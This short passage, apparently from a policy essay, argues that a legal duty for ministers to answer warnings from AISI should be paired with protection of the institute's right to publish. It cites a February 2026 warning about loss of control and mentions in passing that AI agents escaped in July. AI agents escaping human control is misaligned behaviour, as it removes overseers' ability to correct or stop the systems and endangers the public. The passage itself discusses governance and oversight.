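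The duty to reply could make AISI more timid if its directors feared embarrassing ministers, so the law should also protect their right to publish. Even a disappointing reply would help later evaluators. If ministers had been required to answer a formal warning in February 2026 about loss of control, evaluators would now have a statement, dated before the agents escaped in July, of what ministers intended to do.
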